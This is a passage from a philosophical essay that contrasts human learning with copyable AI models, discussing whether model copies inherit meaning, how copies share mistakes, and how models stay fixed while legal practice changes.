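The same distinctions apply to people, but people can't copy their abilities. If a solicitor speaks perfect Spanish, her daughter still has to learn it from the beginning, with years of help from others. Human competence therefore depends on other people again in each generation. A developer can train a translation model once and copy its weights to a thousand computers, and every copy can translate immediately.

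An ordinary copy of a model has a causal connection to the original and through it to the training text, so it isn't a Swampman. Lederman and Mahowald say the kind of connection needed to pass on meaning doesn't require human supervision. But it is odd to ask whether the copy acquired its ability alone, because the copy never learned anything and its history belongs to the whole line of copies. It is also unclear how many individuals there are, since a thousand copies start with the same dispositions and then behave differently as their prompts and stored memories diverge.

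Copies also tend to share mistakes. If a solicitor misreads a clause, a colleague who trained elsewhere may well notice, whereas a second copy of a model is more likely to repeat the first copy's mistake. Evans and colleagues want groups of agents to contain real disagreement, and copying alone won't provide much of it.

A person who takes part in a practice keeps learning as the practice changes. For example, a solicitor hears from colleagues that a court has given an old phrase a new meaning, and she changes her letters. A model's output will reflect the change only if someone retrains the model or describes the change in its prompt. Until then, every copy translates that phrase less accurately than it did before the judgment, even though its weights are the same.
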